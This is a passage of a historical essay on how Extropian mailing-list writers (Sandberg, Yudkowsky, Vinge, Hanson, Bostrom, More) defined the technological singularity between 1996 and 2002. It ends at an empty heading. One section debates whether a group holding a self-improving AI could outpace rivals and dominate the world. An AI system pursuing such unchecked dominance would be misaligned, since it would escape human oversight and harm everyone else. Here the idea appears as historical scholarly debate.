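Broderick said the text he was quoting was recent, but gave no title or date. Sandberg was making the same complaint by the beginning of December 1996, about two weeks after Yudkowsky announced "Staring into the Singularity". Forste (1996), in *Singularity-worship*, quotes a message in which Sandberg said it was time for his "bi-monthly reaction" and declared in capitals that he hated "this silly meme". Sandberg wrote that many Extropians saw the singularity as inevitable, easy and "Destiny itself". He thought this view had no more real support than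 the inevitability of the dictatorship of the proletariat, and he asked to see a well-researched paper on it. Since "Destiny" is also capitalized in the passage Broderick quotes, the text with the three varieties most likely dates from between 1996 and 1998.

Yudkowsky retorted that he hated any meme about events later than 2010. He also denied that his views came from "the tradition of the Apocalypse", and said they came from knowing how impossible it is to imagine someone smarter than yourself. That may be a fair account of why he believed in the singularity, but Sandberg was worried about how the belief affected people.

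Another list member, Peter McCluskey, disagreed with Sandberg on this point and found the idea a powerful motivator. He argued that the more sudden the transition, the easier it is to imagine one person making the difference between a future of friendly beings and a future of hostile ones. Sandberg guessed that 95% of people would react the opposite way. He thought that people who were told an individual can change the entire future would get scared that they or somebody else would mess it up, and would probably ask their politicians to make sure it never happens.

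The 95% was only a guess, but the following August Yudkowsky reported an example himself. In *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, Yudkowsky (1997) told the list about a professor who had read "Staring into the Singularity" and liked it. The professor, who was working on more efficient chickens, then said that perhaps he would retire, since everything he did was going to be obsolete anyway. Yudkowsky talked him out of it by pointing out that the chickens would feed more people and so help bring about the singularity. He admitted to the list that Sandberg had been right that the idea can lead to passivity, and asked how to present it so that this didn't happen again. One professor who quickly changed his mind is enough to show that this can happen, but is weak evidence about people in general.

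Sandberg answered a week later. He contrasted passive optimism, the belief that things will get better and so you may as well relax, with dynamic optimism, the belief that *we* can make things better. He advised telling people that they can determine what kind of singularity it will be. He described several possibilities. A small elite with nanotechnology might leave everybody else far behind, or everyone might merge into one being. New kinds of beings might multiply, as animals did in the Cambrian explosion, or people might ignore what was happening and let events unfold without trying to control them. He wrote that individual choices would make each of these more or less likely.

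These outcomes don't define the singularity, but they show that Sandberg used the word for a broad transition that could go in very different directions. Yudkowsky, by contrast, used it for an event that happens to every civilisation that survives long enough, and he thought the main thing left to decide was how soon.

### A process instead of a rapture

Sandberg gave his own definition on 10 December 1998. Andrew Ducker, a list member, had noticed that people seemed to mean different things by the singularity and suggested a poll on what it was, what would cause it and why it was a good thing. Sandberg (1998) replied that everybody seemed to have their own definition, which made the subject hard to discuss well. He added that many of the current versions smacked of millenarianism, the expectation that history is about to end in a perfect age.

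Sandberg then returned to Vinge, who, as he remembered it, had first used the word for the point at which "intelligence amplification of any kind" speeds up development enormously. Sandberg pointed out that this needs neither a "super AI" nor a "homo sapiens v2.0", and that it would be enough for the effective collective intelligence of humankind to grow very quickly. By his account, Vinge defined the singularity first and only then discussed why it would be hard or impossible to predict anything beyond it. Sandberg thought this second topic had "clearly tainted our discussions".

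Sandberg was paraphrasing from memory, and his definition is looser than the one in Vinge's 1993 essay. Vinge included networks of computers and their users among his four routes, but he expected such a network to wake up as a superhuman entity. Sandberg's definition required only that humanity as a whole get much better at solving problems, so a world of ordinary people with excellent tools and ways of working together would qualify.

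Finally, Sandberg said he preferred to see the singularity "as a process rather than some mythical rapture". He wrote that technology, knowledge and human development all feed back into one another, and that this positive feedback keeps "growing ever stronger".

Yudkowsky also defined the singularity by positive feedback that year, but he and Sandberg disagreed about what feeds back. In Yudkowsky's loop, smarter minds make still smarter minds. His slow stage, Horizon, resembles Sandberg's process because technology and intelligence take turns improving each other, but it begins only with the first transhuman. In Sandberg's loop, better medicine, schools, computers and markets all speed one another up. Greater-than-human intelligence might also contribute, but the loop does not require any individual mind to become smarter than a human.

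Sandberg's definition makes the singularity hard to date because it doesn't specify how strong the feedback must be. Technology and knowledge have reinforced each other since at least the beginning of agriculture, and even ordinary exponential growth involves positive feedback. By his definition, one could say that the singularity began ten thousand years ago or that it hasn't begun yet. If the term referred to the first mind smarter than any human, people could at least debate when that event would happen.

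He might have accepted this. In a January 1999 post, Sandberg compared the singularity to the industrial revolution, which was real and enormous although no one can name the day it started. He again paraphrased Vinge, this time as saying that intelligence amplification speeds up progress "in the whole of society". He wrote that this made the singularity a historical development and an abstract process, not a "personal force". Vinge knew that one or a few individuals might get ahead, but Sandberg thought Vinge's overall view was closer to what the list called a Swell, which lifts everyone, than to a Spike, in which a few take over. (He apologised to Broderick, who used "Spike" for the singularity in general.) Sandberg also thought a Swell was more likely, given economics and how technology develops.

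In the same post he explained how the idea went wrong. People started with the millenarian feeling that something big would happen in their lifetimes. Technological determinism made them think it was inevitable, and transhumanism made them think it would involve nanotechnology, AI and uploading. This combination let them dismiss any counterargument by saying that future minds would be too smart for our reasoning to apply. It also encouraged them to treat a complex process as a single, indivisible thing. Sandberg imagined a customer at "Uncle Eli's Shop of Technological Determinism" (presumably named for Eliezer) who asks for a history without a singularity and is told the shop has none.

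Sandberg's attitude to the singularity seems to have changed within weeks. In December he wrote that the feedback process "shows why I think it is a good thing". In January he counted himself among those who don't believe the singularity is inevitable and have no view on whether they want it. The most likely explanation is that he used the same name for both his own process, which he welcomed, and what he called "the big 'S' Singularity", some kind of omnipotent merged being expected after 2020. His December reasoning is weak in any case, because feedback strengthens whatever is in the loop, and new knowledge helps people develop weapons as readily as medicines.

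### The definitions on his website

Sandberg gave a different account on *The Singularity*, part of his Transhuman Page. He reported that people usually use the term for a future time when society, science and the economy change so quickly that "we cannot even imagine what will happen", and when humanity turns into posthumanity. This combines the Wall with something like the Transcension. He added that some people thought the whole idea was "technocalyptic dreaming". The page has no date, but it links to a June 1998 paper by Hanson and to the discussion of Vinge that Hanson edited that year, so the surviving version dates from 1998 or later.

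Nanotechnology Now's *extropian sites*, a page of terms and links, credits Sandberg with another definition of the singularity: a point or short period in the future when "our self-guided evolutionary development accelerates enormously". In this definition, nanotechnology, neuroscience, AI and perhaps uploading drive the acceleration, and nobody can reliably conceive of anything that comes later.

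Sandberg published this on what he called "my terminology page", and quoted it on the list in September 2001 to help someone who was confusing the singularity with the Omega Point, a supposed end state of the universe in which intelligence controls everything. But Sandberg probably didn't write it. That December, More (2001) posted an almost identical entry in a lexicon of Extropian terms, which he said had first appeared almost ten years earlier and had last been properly updated in 1994. More put Vinge's name and the year 1986 after the entry, which may credit Vinge with the term rather than the text of the entry.

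Sandberg's glossary, the Transhuman Page's *Word Page*, shares several other entries with More's lexicon word for word, such as "disasterbation" (idle fantasy about catastrophes). When someone asked the list for a glossary in 1997, Sandberg replied that he had "gathered" some terms on his website. So this was most likely the community's definition, which Sandberg passed on. He was willing to use it even though it makes unpredictability part of the meaning, which he had complained about in 1998.

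Sandberg may have given a talk called "Friendly Superintelligence" at the Extropy Institute's Extro5 conference in San Jose in June 2001. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where he later worked, included it in a long list of talks by its staff. The entry doesn't name a speaker, but it appears among other talks that seem to be his. Even if he gave it, the title is no evidence that he defined the singularity in terms of superintelligence.

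### Could one small group leave everyone else behind?

In Hanson's 1998 discussion, Sandberg asked whether fast technological change would drive groups apart, possibly until one small group dominated the world. His contribution was not about how to define the singularity.

He began with the arguments for this view. Technology accumulates. Civilisations have lost individual techniques, such as the recipe for Roman concrete, but a Greek engineer could generally do what Egyptian engineers had done centuries earlier, and more. If technology grows exponentially, the differences between groups grow exponentially too. Advantages can also reinforce themselves. Sandberg gave the example of researchers in developing countries who could not afford the important journals and then struggled to publish in them because they had few cited publications.

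But technology also spreads. People sell it, teach it and publish it, and a latecomer can skip the expensive early stages. Swedes still called the mobile phone a "yuppie-nalle", or yuppie's teddy bear, a name from the 1980s, when almost nobody but the rich had one. By 1998 a sizeable share of the population had one. Sandberg cited a graph from *Forbes* which suggested that each new technology was spreading faster than the ones before it. He argued that whether groups drift apart depends on how fast technology spreads compared with how fast it grows.

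He gave no equations, but a simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose the leader's technology grows at a rate a per year. A follower's technology grows at a rate b through its own work, and the follower also copies from the leader at a rate d times the gap between them. In the long run, the follower's level settles at this fraction of the leader's:

d/(d + a − b)

If both grow equally fast by their own efforts, the fraction is 1, so the follower catches up in proportion, however fast they grow, although the absolute gap may still widen. If the leader's extra growth, a − b, equals d, the follower ends up at half the leader's level, and if it is nine times d, at a tenth. One group can therefore leave the others far behind only if its extra growth is much larger than the rate at which they can copy it.

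Sandberg doubted that a small group could do this, because as knowledge grows, nobody can keep up with all of it and people specialise. An ambitious project then needs specialists from many fields, which a small group will not have and cannot hire without ceasing to be small. He guessed that the smallest group able to go on developing technology indefinitely was "somewhere between the entire world economy and the population of a small nation".

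He applied the same thinking to what he called dominant technologies, which would give their first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. People had proposed nuclear weapons, nanotechnology and superintelligent AI as candidates. He set demanding conditions for a technology to qualify. It must be impossible to stop with any other technology, including simple methods such as hiding and infiltration. The owner must be able to detect any attempt to develop a rival technology and be far enough ahead to prevent it. The owner must also be clearly willing to use the technology, even if desperate opponents might strike back irrationally.

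Nuclear weapons had failed this test, since the United States could not control their development worldwide. Sandberg expected superintelligence and nanotechnology to fail it too, because there would be plenty of earlier research, competing groups and early prototypes.

The nuclear example is weaker than it looks. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not try to stop the Soviet programme by force, which shows, at least in part, that an owner may be unwilling to dominate. A more ruthless owner, or one with a longer lead, might have behaved differently.

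If Sandberg was right, the abrupt transition Yudkowsky expected is unlikely. A laboratory with a self-improving AI would have competitors with similar programs. It would depend on other companies for chips, electricity and experimental results, and its discoveries would leak. Greater-than-human intelligence could still arrive, but probably in many places and over years. Sandberg was unsure whether intelligence amplification would keep groups at similar levels of capability. He thought it would greatly increase the rate of growth and might also help technology spread, but he couldn't tell which effect would be stronger.

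The case against Sandberg is that a self-improving AI may not need the wider economy. His argument about specialists rests on the fact that humans take decades to learn one field. If a program can learn a field, its owner can copy it and have each copy learn a different one, so a full range of specialists might fit into one building. Copying between groups can also go only one way, because the AI can read everything the rest of the world publishes while its owner publishes nothing. In the model, a rises and d falls.

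A faster transition makes this worse for the followers. The mobile phone took more than a decade to spread through Sweden, but Yudkowsky thought a seed AI might complete its transition in a fraction of a second. He also expected it to develop nanotechnology soon afterwards, so it would not need anyone else's factories.

This reply assumes that an AI can make most of its improvements by rewriting its own software, and that the gains don't shrink with each round. If each step requires a new generation of chips or a year of experiments, the AI is still part of the economy that Sandberg described, where it has to pay suppliers and rivals can watch what it does. Nobody in 1998 had much evidence either way. In January 1999, Sandberg wrote that whether enhanced individuals could hold out against huge merged minds depended a lot on "the scaling properties of intelligence", and that none of them had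 any clue about those.

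## Why did the 1998 discussion with Vinge not settle the definition?

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson complained that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one topic. To narrow the discussion, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept alone, and 13 did, including Hanson. Vinge replied to all of them, and the argument continued on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September 1998, where anyone could take part.

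Hanson invited I. J. Good, Hans Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, but none of them wrote a commentary. Most of those who did were science fiction writers or people already active in transhumanist circles, and some wrote about something else. Sandberg wrote about how technology spreads, and Damien Sullivan sent in an old post against Yudkowsky.

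The plan could work only if Vinge had a definite concept and the others were willing to argue about his concept instead of their own.

### Bostrom's question

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, asked what exactly belonged to the definition. He found three separate ideas behind the word:

- Verticality: a time when technology develops extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
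- Unpredictability: a time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Bostrom thought Vinge believed all three claims, but he couldn't tell whether they were all part of what Vinge meant by "singularity". If Verticality and Superintelligence came true but people could still predict a good deal about what would happen next, it was unclear whether there would have been no singularity or one whose nature Vinge had misjudged. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but he wanted an answer so that people would stop talking past one another.

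The choice of definition affects what evidence can show. If the definition includes all three ideas, nobody can discover a predictable singularity, because anything predictable would not qualify. If it includes only Superintelligence, the other two ideas are forecasts about what will follow, which may turn out to be wrong.

Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made Unpredictability a defining feature. If nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, he argued, nobody has a reason to steer towards a good one. He predicted that a superintelligence would colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also predicted that it would keep whatever values its creators gave it and be powerful enough to shape the world to fit them. We could therefore learn roughly where the world was heading by working out what those creators would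 want. This inference holds only if the creators give it the values they intended, and Bostrom acknowledged that they might make a serious mistake.

Vinge replied that Verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, which took speed out of the definition. He and Bostrom agreed that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not bring a singularity, but for different reasons. Bostrom expected very fast progress in that case, held back by the difficulty of designing complex machines. Vinge expected the tools and the design problems to become so complex that progress as a whole would level off. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence about the definition than it seems, because Vinge's scenario lacks both rapid progress and superintelligence.

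At the head of his replies Vinge put two claims, which he called his starting place. He repeated them in his answer to Damien Broderick and again on the list:

1. If technical progress continues for another few years, the creation of superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome.
2. Once superhuman intelligence exists, progress will take forms that are "qualitatively less understandable" than the advances of the past.

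Vinge's first claim is Bostrom's Superintelligence without the requirement that the intelligence be artificial. His second is a much milder version of Unpredictability. But both are forecasts, and neither defines "singularity". If superhuman intelligence arrived and we understood the resulting progress perfectly well, Vinge's second claim would be false, and people could still disagree about whether a singularity had taken place. Bostrom had asked about almost exactly this case.

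### Infinity and the name

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, objected that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. He meant that nothing works perfectly and something always gets in the way. For example, the equation dx/dt = kx² has a finite-time singularity, but subtracting a term for resistance gives dx/dt = kx² − cx³, in which a quantity that starts small levels off at k/c.

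Vinge agreed, and said that his version of a singularity did not imply that anything became infinite. Benford's point counts against growth curves such as Yudkowsky's 1996 doubling series. It has little bearing on whether minds smarter than ours will exist, because k/c could be far above the human level.

Peter McCluskey blamed the name "singularity". He thought the idea was useful for getting people to stop assuming that progress follows a straight line, and he wanted them to expect an S-shaped curve instead. But he wrote that the word's mathematical associations encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect a square wave, in which the world jumps abruptly from one level to another. He suggested calling it "the transcendence" or "the transcension".

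Vinge conceded that the hint of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness. He liked "the transcendence", though he noted its religious associations. That alternative is unlikely to have reassured Sandberg, who used "Transcension" for the version of the singularity he considered most dangerous.

Another candidate was "Concept Horizon", which Alexander Chislenko, one of the commentators, preferred because a horizon depends on who is looking and moves as the observer moves. In a reply on the list on 19 September, Vinge granted that a person who became greater than human would properly regard the singularity as a horizon. He kept his own word partly because he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and partly because "horizon" suggests that the same traveller arrives on the other side. He wrote that a child includes the embryo it grew from, but he did not think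 "horizon" was the right metaphor for a change that large. His reply makes the singularity depend on the observer to some extent, since it is a break for people who stay as they are but might not be one for those who change.

### Would we understand them?

The commentators attacked unknowability more than anything else. This surprised Vinge, who was used to people doubting that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human.

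In earlier work, Vinge had compared humans in a posthuman world to goldfish in ours. Hanson thought this overlooked a difference in kind. Goldfish can't understand us because they can't think abstractly about anything. Humans have general language, and theories of logic and computation distinguish sharply between systems that can express a wide range of claims and those that can't. Once a mind has that generality, Hanson argued, how well it understands another mind depends mainly on how much it knows about minds. Individual humans can handle only so much complexity, but groups already manage systems that no single member understands.

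This last step is doubtful, because a group may be able to run a system that no member fully understands, even if nobody can foresee what it will do.

Hal Finney reached a similar conclusion on the list through an analogy with insects. A butterfly has no idea what a human is, but it instinctively avoids us as large animals, and this rough prediction of our behavior is good enough for it to survive. Finney thought we might likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions about posthumans while missing nearly everything about their mental lives.

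Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, treated unknowability as a separate hypothesis that needed its own defence. By his analysis, Vinge's singularity required three claims to be true. The first was that AIs would take over every area in which human superiority had been important. The second was that, if they did, we would be unable to make predictions beyond that point. The third, which Nielsen called the Defeatist Hypothesis, was that new technology would allow anything that the laws of physics allow. People took this third claim as a reason to give up on prediction.

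He considered the first highly questionable. Very intelligent beings may not want to run everything; he pointed out that Richard Feynman never ran for president. And humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth because they mostly don't compete for the same things.

Nielsen answered the other two hypotheses by arguing that prediction does not require certainty. Before the American election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. Ruling something out is also useful. In 1982, physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only elementary facts known since the 1920s. We can therefore discover limits on a superintelligence's technology without knowing what that technology will be. He admitted that such limits are arguably not the interesting part, and that he wasn't sure how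 much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions, which most people would want to know about.

Vinge conceded points to both critics. He told Nielsen that humans and superhumans might well coexist, and that we might even mistake a superhuman intelligence for a force of nature. He recalled once suggesting that after the singularity people could attain any goal they could state and objectively measure, and he accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals they could not attain. These concessions did little to weaken his position, since his two core claims don't include dominance or unlimited technology.

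Vinge told Hanson that he had no "killer argument", only an intuition that superhumans would be unknowable. He still had that intuition, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind, while an enormous amount of unconscious processing supplied it with ideas. Such a creature would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. He was prepared to defend only the mild claim that progress in a superhuman world would be less knowable than progress in the past.

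Hanson had also begged Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded anyone for analysing life after the singularity. Vinge didn't, but he said that he liked such speculation himself, and that if the change came slowly it would be "a matter of life and death" to engage in it.

On 7 September, the second day of the open discussion, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him on this point. The discussion had narrowed Vinge's claim. Three years earlier he had told *Wired* that things beyond the singularity were completely unknowable, and now he was defending only "less understandable". The weaker phrase is easier to believe but doesn't identify a particular event. People could also call quantum mechanics "less understandable", and Chislenko thought most people had already lost the ability to understand where civilisation was going.

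### How fast, and why?

Hanson now considered timing the central issue. He thought most people would agree that our descendants might build superhuman AIs and an unimaginable world given a billion years. Vinge's radical claim, as Hanson read it, was that the AIs would appear within decades and transform the world within a few years after that.

In his commentary, Hanson had attacked the idea that smarter entities would produce still smarter ones ever faster. He wrote that some people picture an engineer redesigning itself to be 1% smarter. They assume that greater intelligence speeds up the work and that each further 1% is no harder than the last. On those assumptions, the engineer's intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's doubling series.

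Hanson thought the work usually does get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and further schooling eventually adds less. Factory workers improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Average IQ scores rose a great deal during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. For decades, better computers had helped engineers design chips without speeding up Moore's law, because the chips had become harder to design.

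The chip example is the most relevant because computers were helping to make better computers, although the process still depended on human engineers. The other examples involve brains that could learn but not redesign themselves, so Yudkowsky's answer to Max More, that humans have never undergone recursive self-improvement, applies to them too.

Hanson also distinguished a single jump in output from faster growth. If calculation becomes cheaper, some kinds of production become cheaper too, and the world economy gets larger, but it doesn't have to grow faster afterwards.

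More's main objection to a sudden transformation was that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity improved much, because they first had to reorganise their work. He thought the effect of superintelligences would depend on how many there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. A few of them would not speed up the whole economy very much, he thought, and he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". But he allowed that physical change could come quickly if full-blown nanotechnology and robotics already existed when the superintelligence arrived.

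Vinge's answer is scattered across several replies. He referred More to his earlier remarks on the speed of the transition, adding that a slow one would be much safer and that he hoped for it. But he told Benford that the new beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people left behind. He also told Sandberg that new technologies would be so superior and so easy to install that even people with huge investments in the old ones would have to switch. If he was right about either, More's superintelligence would not have to wait for existing institutions. But he offered both as intuitions and did not explain where the new infrastructure would come from.

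Vinge's argument was the evolutionary analogy from his 1993 essay, in which faster simulation brings faster progress. Hanson read this as a claim that progress speeds up when processors do, and he gave two counterexamples. Over the hundred thousand years up to about a century earlier, progress had accelerated greatly while the speed of the human brain stayed the same. Since then, computers had become enormously faster, but the rate of progress had barely changed.

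The first counterexample shows only that progress can accelerate for other reasons. The second is more serious, but Finney reasonably replied that computers might still be contributing too little for anyone to notice. Once their total power exceeded that of all human brains, which he expected within a few decades, the effect could be large. Hanson answered that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current rate, the doubling time would be about two years, which might still be too slow for Vinge's scenario.

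Vinge described how the runaway might fail to happen. In his reply to More, he asked readers to imagine analysts in 2050 explaining why it had been obvious all along that there would be no singularity. They might cite what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the principle that the effectiveness of a software system can rise only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each doubling of hardware effectiveness would then improve software by the same modest amount. Vinge stressed that he was not asserting this principle, and that as stated it was a "bungle" because he hadn't said how to measure a software system's effectiveness. But it is a form of Hanson's objection that gains become harder to get.

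He also suggested how to tell which future was coming. If programmers went on treating large systems as deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods, and if in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems were best described as something like animals, a singularity was likely. Another sign would be lasting technological unemployment, in which the lost jobs did not reappear in other industries.

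### Hanson gives up

By 11 September the discussion was drifting away from Vinge. When Yudkowsky tried to defend the singularity with his own model of a self-improving AI, Hanson replied that he had asked about Vinge's concept to avoid "this elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky answered that Vinge was busy and that he was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity". He thought the list could find out facts about Earth but not about Vinge's mind. Because he believed that Vinge had merely noticed a real event, he gave Vinge's opinion of it no special authority.

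Vinge didn't insist on a single definition. In his reply to Sandberg, he agreed that people could reasonably use "singularity" in several ways related to technical progress, and said he limited his own use to "one particular form of progress" and its consequences. He also didn't correct Yudkowsky's definition of the singularity as runaway positive feedback. He said he felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's commentary and that this was a reason to be careful. Yudkowsky had argued that the singularity was both good and almost inevitable, and Vinge observed that many successful ideologies had relied on the same combination, whether or not they were true.

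Hanson and Vinge had different understandings of what Vinge had ruled out. Hanson had declined to discuss a scenario of Bostrom's, in which nanotechnology leads to uploaded human minds, because he thought Vinge had disavowed it. On 16 September, Vinge wrote to the list that he didn't think he had written that scenario off. He added that Hanson might understand Vinge's earlier statements better than Vinge himself did, in which case Vinge might have to take back his words.

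In the same message Vinge divided the possible futures into three kinds. Either there is no singularity (or nobody can recognise it), or there is a "hard takeoff", in which the passage to far greater intelligence is very fast, or there is a "soft takeoff", in which it is slow. He then listed the likeliest scenarios in order, while calling it foolish to bet and dating his odds to the second:

1. A very hard takeoff through fine-grained distributed systems, in which intelligence emerges from many small computing elements working together.
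2. No singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines gradually become a single superorganism.

Vinge thought Metaman would probably involve a very gentle takeoff, yet he counted it as a singularity. This is better evidence of what he meant by the term than his two core claims. In 1998, he did not think a singularity had to be fast, a point his 1993 essay had left in doubt.

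But including Metaman made the event harder to identify. Vinge mentioned a man at a 1982 AI conference who thought this version of the singularity had happened centuries ago. Sullivan had argued something similar on the list three days earlier. He wrote that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747, so companies already produce things beyond any individual mind. As far as superhuman accomplishments go, he thought the singularity had already happened or was under way. If an organised society can count as a superhuman intelligence, its arrival is no easier to date than Sandberg's feedback process.

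Half an hour after forwarding Vinge's message, Hanson posted a reply that began "O.K. Uncle". He said he had been wrong to assume that Vinge's concept was specific enough to hold people's attention. He wrote that Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson added that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast the changes would follow, but that these opinions were not part of the concept and Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on them or defend them.

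Two days later, Hanson had turned to Yudkowsky's doubling argument, which he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent case for explosive economic growth. He still didn't accept it, pointing out that the number of humans had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how quickly computers improved. Yudkowsky replied that he had intended the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument.

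The participants did not adopt a common definition afterwards either. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, a later dialogue with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, More still offered three definitions, because the term "means different things to different people". Many later readers saw only part of the 1998 discussion. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprints comments by eight of the thirteen commentators and lists neither Vinge nor Yudkowsky as a contributor.

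Hanson's complaint about speed was mostly fair. Vinge said outright in his 1993 essay that progress will be much more rapid once greater-than-human intelligence drives it. When Hanson and More challenged this claim, he called it plausible and repeated his analogy. He admitted that his scenarios contradicted one another, which is reasonable for someone exploring possibilities but gives a critic little to refute. Hanson was less fair about how soon the Singularity would happen. Vinge had published a range of dates, 2005 to 2030, used the phrase "another few years" in the first of his core claims, and had just listed signs that would show whether he was wrong.

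It is harder to argue that the concept itself was too vague. Vinge consistently tied the singularity to greater-than-human intelligence, and in 2005 still described the essential change as creativity and intellect that surpass those of present-day humans. This description leaves unclear what counts as an intellect, as Metaman shows, but it is clear enough to exclude the Extropians' inflexion point and a future of rapid progress by ordinary human minds. Hanson wanted a model of how quickly such intelligence would transform the economy, but Vinge could have defined the singularity precisely without such a model.

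## How did the word come to mean smarter-than-human intelligence between 2000 and 2002?

Hanson's 1998 discussion ended without a shared definition. Over the next few years Yudkowsky promoted one so persistently that a member of the Extropians list named it after him. He defined the singularity as the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence through any technology. This was simpler than his 1998 definition, which had also required runaway feedback. It became the definition used by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), where he worked from 2000. But many Extropians who discussed the word in these years still meant something else by it.

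### A letter to a programmers' magazine

In the December 1999 issue of *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a magazine for programmers, the columnist Michael Swaine wrote about the singularity. By Yudkowsky's account, Swaine used the word to mean the rushing pace of change, graphs of processing power that shoot upwards, and a resulting "massive failure in the art of predicting the future". Yudkowsky objected in a letter, "The True Name of the Singularity", which the magazine published in March 2000. He granted that people now often used the word in Swaine's way, but said this was not its historical meaning.

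In his account, "singularity" was a mathematical term for a function going to infinity before physicists used it for the centre of a black hole. Vinge borrowed it from the physicists to describe how hard it is to understand a future containing beings more intelligent than the person writing about it. Later, the word became associated with infinities again.

Yudkowsky blamed two groups for this. One group wanted to calculate when Vinge's event would happen, so they drew graphs. The most famous compared computers with brains and gave 2035, the date in the Extropians' FAQ. Others projected when materials science would reach the level of single atoms, or when human lifespans would start to lengthen by more than a year every year. The other group asked what would happen *after* the singularity. They reasoned that minds with enhanced intelligence would be better at enhancing intelligence, and some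 of them, including Yudkowsky himself, speculated "half-seriously" that the process goes to infinity. He illustrated this with his old doubling series.

He thought that these two ideas had "sort of heterodyned", a term from radio engineering for mixing two signals to produce a new one, so people mistook any graph of the future that goes to infinity, for whatever reason, for the singularity. His example was world population, which fitted a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2029 much better than it fitted an exponential. On such a curve, the population doubles whenever the time left halves, so the six billion people of 2000 would have become twelve billion by the middle of 2014. (The real figure was about 7.3 billion.) As Yudkowsky pointed out, the curve has nothing to do with enhancing intelligence. But it contains a mathematical singularity, so people easily confused it with Vinge's.

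This history is incomplete, since it leaves out von Neumann and the Extropians' inflexion point, but Yudkowsky openly acknowledged his own part in the confusion. In 1996 he had recommended using the doubling series to introduce newcomers to the singularity. People who learned the word that way could understandably think it referred to a graph that goes to infinity.

He ended the letter by saying that the word really refers to the arrival of minds more intelligent than humans, and to "the breakdown of our predictions as a result". This definition no longer includes feedback, but it still includes the failure of prediction. The words "as a result" make that failure a consequence of the arrival, yet he made it part of the word's meaning. So the letter does not settle Bostrom's 1998 question of whether the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence would be a singularity if people could still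 predict a good deal.

### From believer to activist

Yudkowsky dated *The Singularitarian Principles* 1 January 2000, two months before the letter appeared. The surviving text is a revision of 19 April 2001, so some of its wording may be later than the letter.

Yudkowsky credited the word "Singularitarian" to Mark Plus, who had used it in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky changed "-arian" to mean an active advocate instead of a believer, and "Singularity" to mean the event itself instead of the idea of it. He defined a Singularitarian as someone who believed that creating greater-than-human intelligence by technology was desirable, "and who works to that end". He roughly rated helping when an opportunity happened to arise as 25% commitment, looking for opportunities as 50%, and full-scale planning as 80%.

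People working to bring about an enormous transformation need to know what would count as success, while those who merely expect one can leave the details vague. The first mind smarter than any human is a clearer target than an ever-faster pace of change. This may be why Yudkowsky chose his definition, though he didn't give it as a reason.

He accepted that Singularitarians could disagree about how large the gap between humans and transhumans would be, whether the singularity would be comprehensible, and "whether or not positive feedback is involved". In 1998 he had written that runaway positive feedback *defines* the singularity, but he now treated its role as a matter of opinion. He argued that such opinions should make little difference to what people did. Someone who expected faster economic growth to end poverty and hunger should probably divide their efforts in about the same way as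 someone who expected the whole planet to become nanocomputers.

Yudkowsky even counted people who defined the singularity as a drastic global change caused by accelerating technology as Singularitarians, provided they worked to bring it about. Their definition was close to the usage he had corrected in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*.

He was much stricter about religion and mysticism. He required the singularity to be a natural event that people bring about with technology. Anyone who believed it would trigger Armageddon could say so if they kept the two terms separate, and anyone who mainly wanted Armageddon should call themselves an "Armageddonist". Greater-than-human intelligence also had to involve an improvement in hardware. AI, altered brains, and direct links between brains and computers would count, but a new philosophy that made its followers think better would not. "I'm just trying to keep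 the word - and the meme - clean," he wrote, explaining that powerful concepts are easy to distort or hijack.

Yudkowsky's own usage in the *Principles* was not entirely consistent. To explain why a Singularitarian must want the singularity for everyone, he imagined a woman who hopes to be the first person to upload her mind and to leave the rest of humanity behind. He said that she is trying to cause a singularity but is not a Singularitarian, much as someone who wants liberty only for himself is not a libertarian. She is trying to cause one if the singularity is "simply the creation of greater-than-human intelligence", as he wrote in the same passage. But in the preface he had called it a drastic global change that the existence of such intelligence brings about. That change includes much of what happens after the creation, which could itself take place in one laboratory without anyone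 outside noticing.

### The institute's definition

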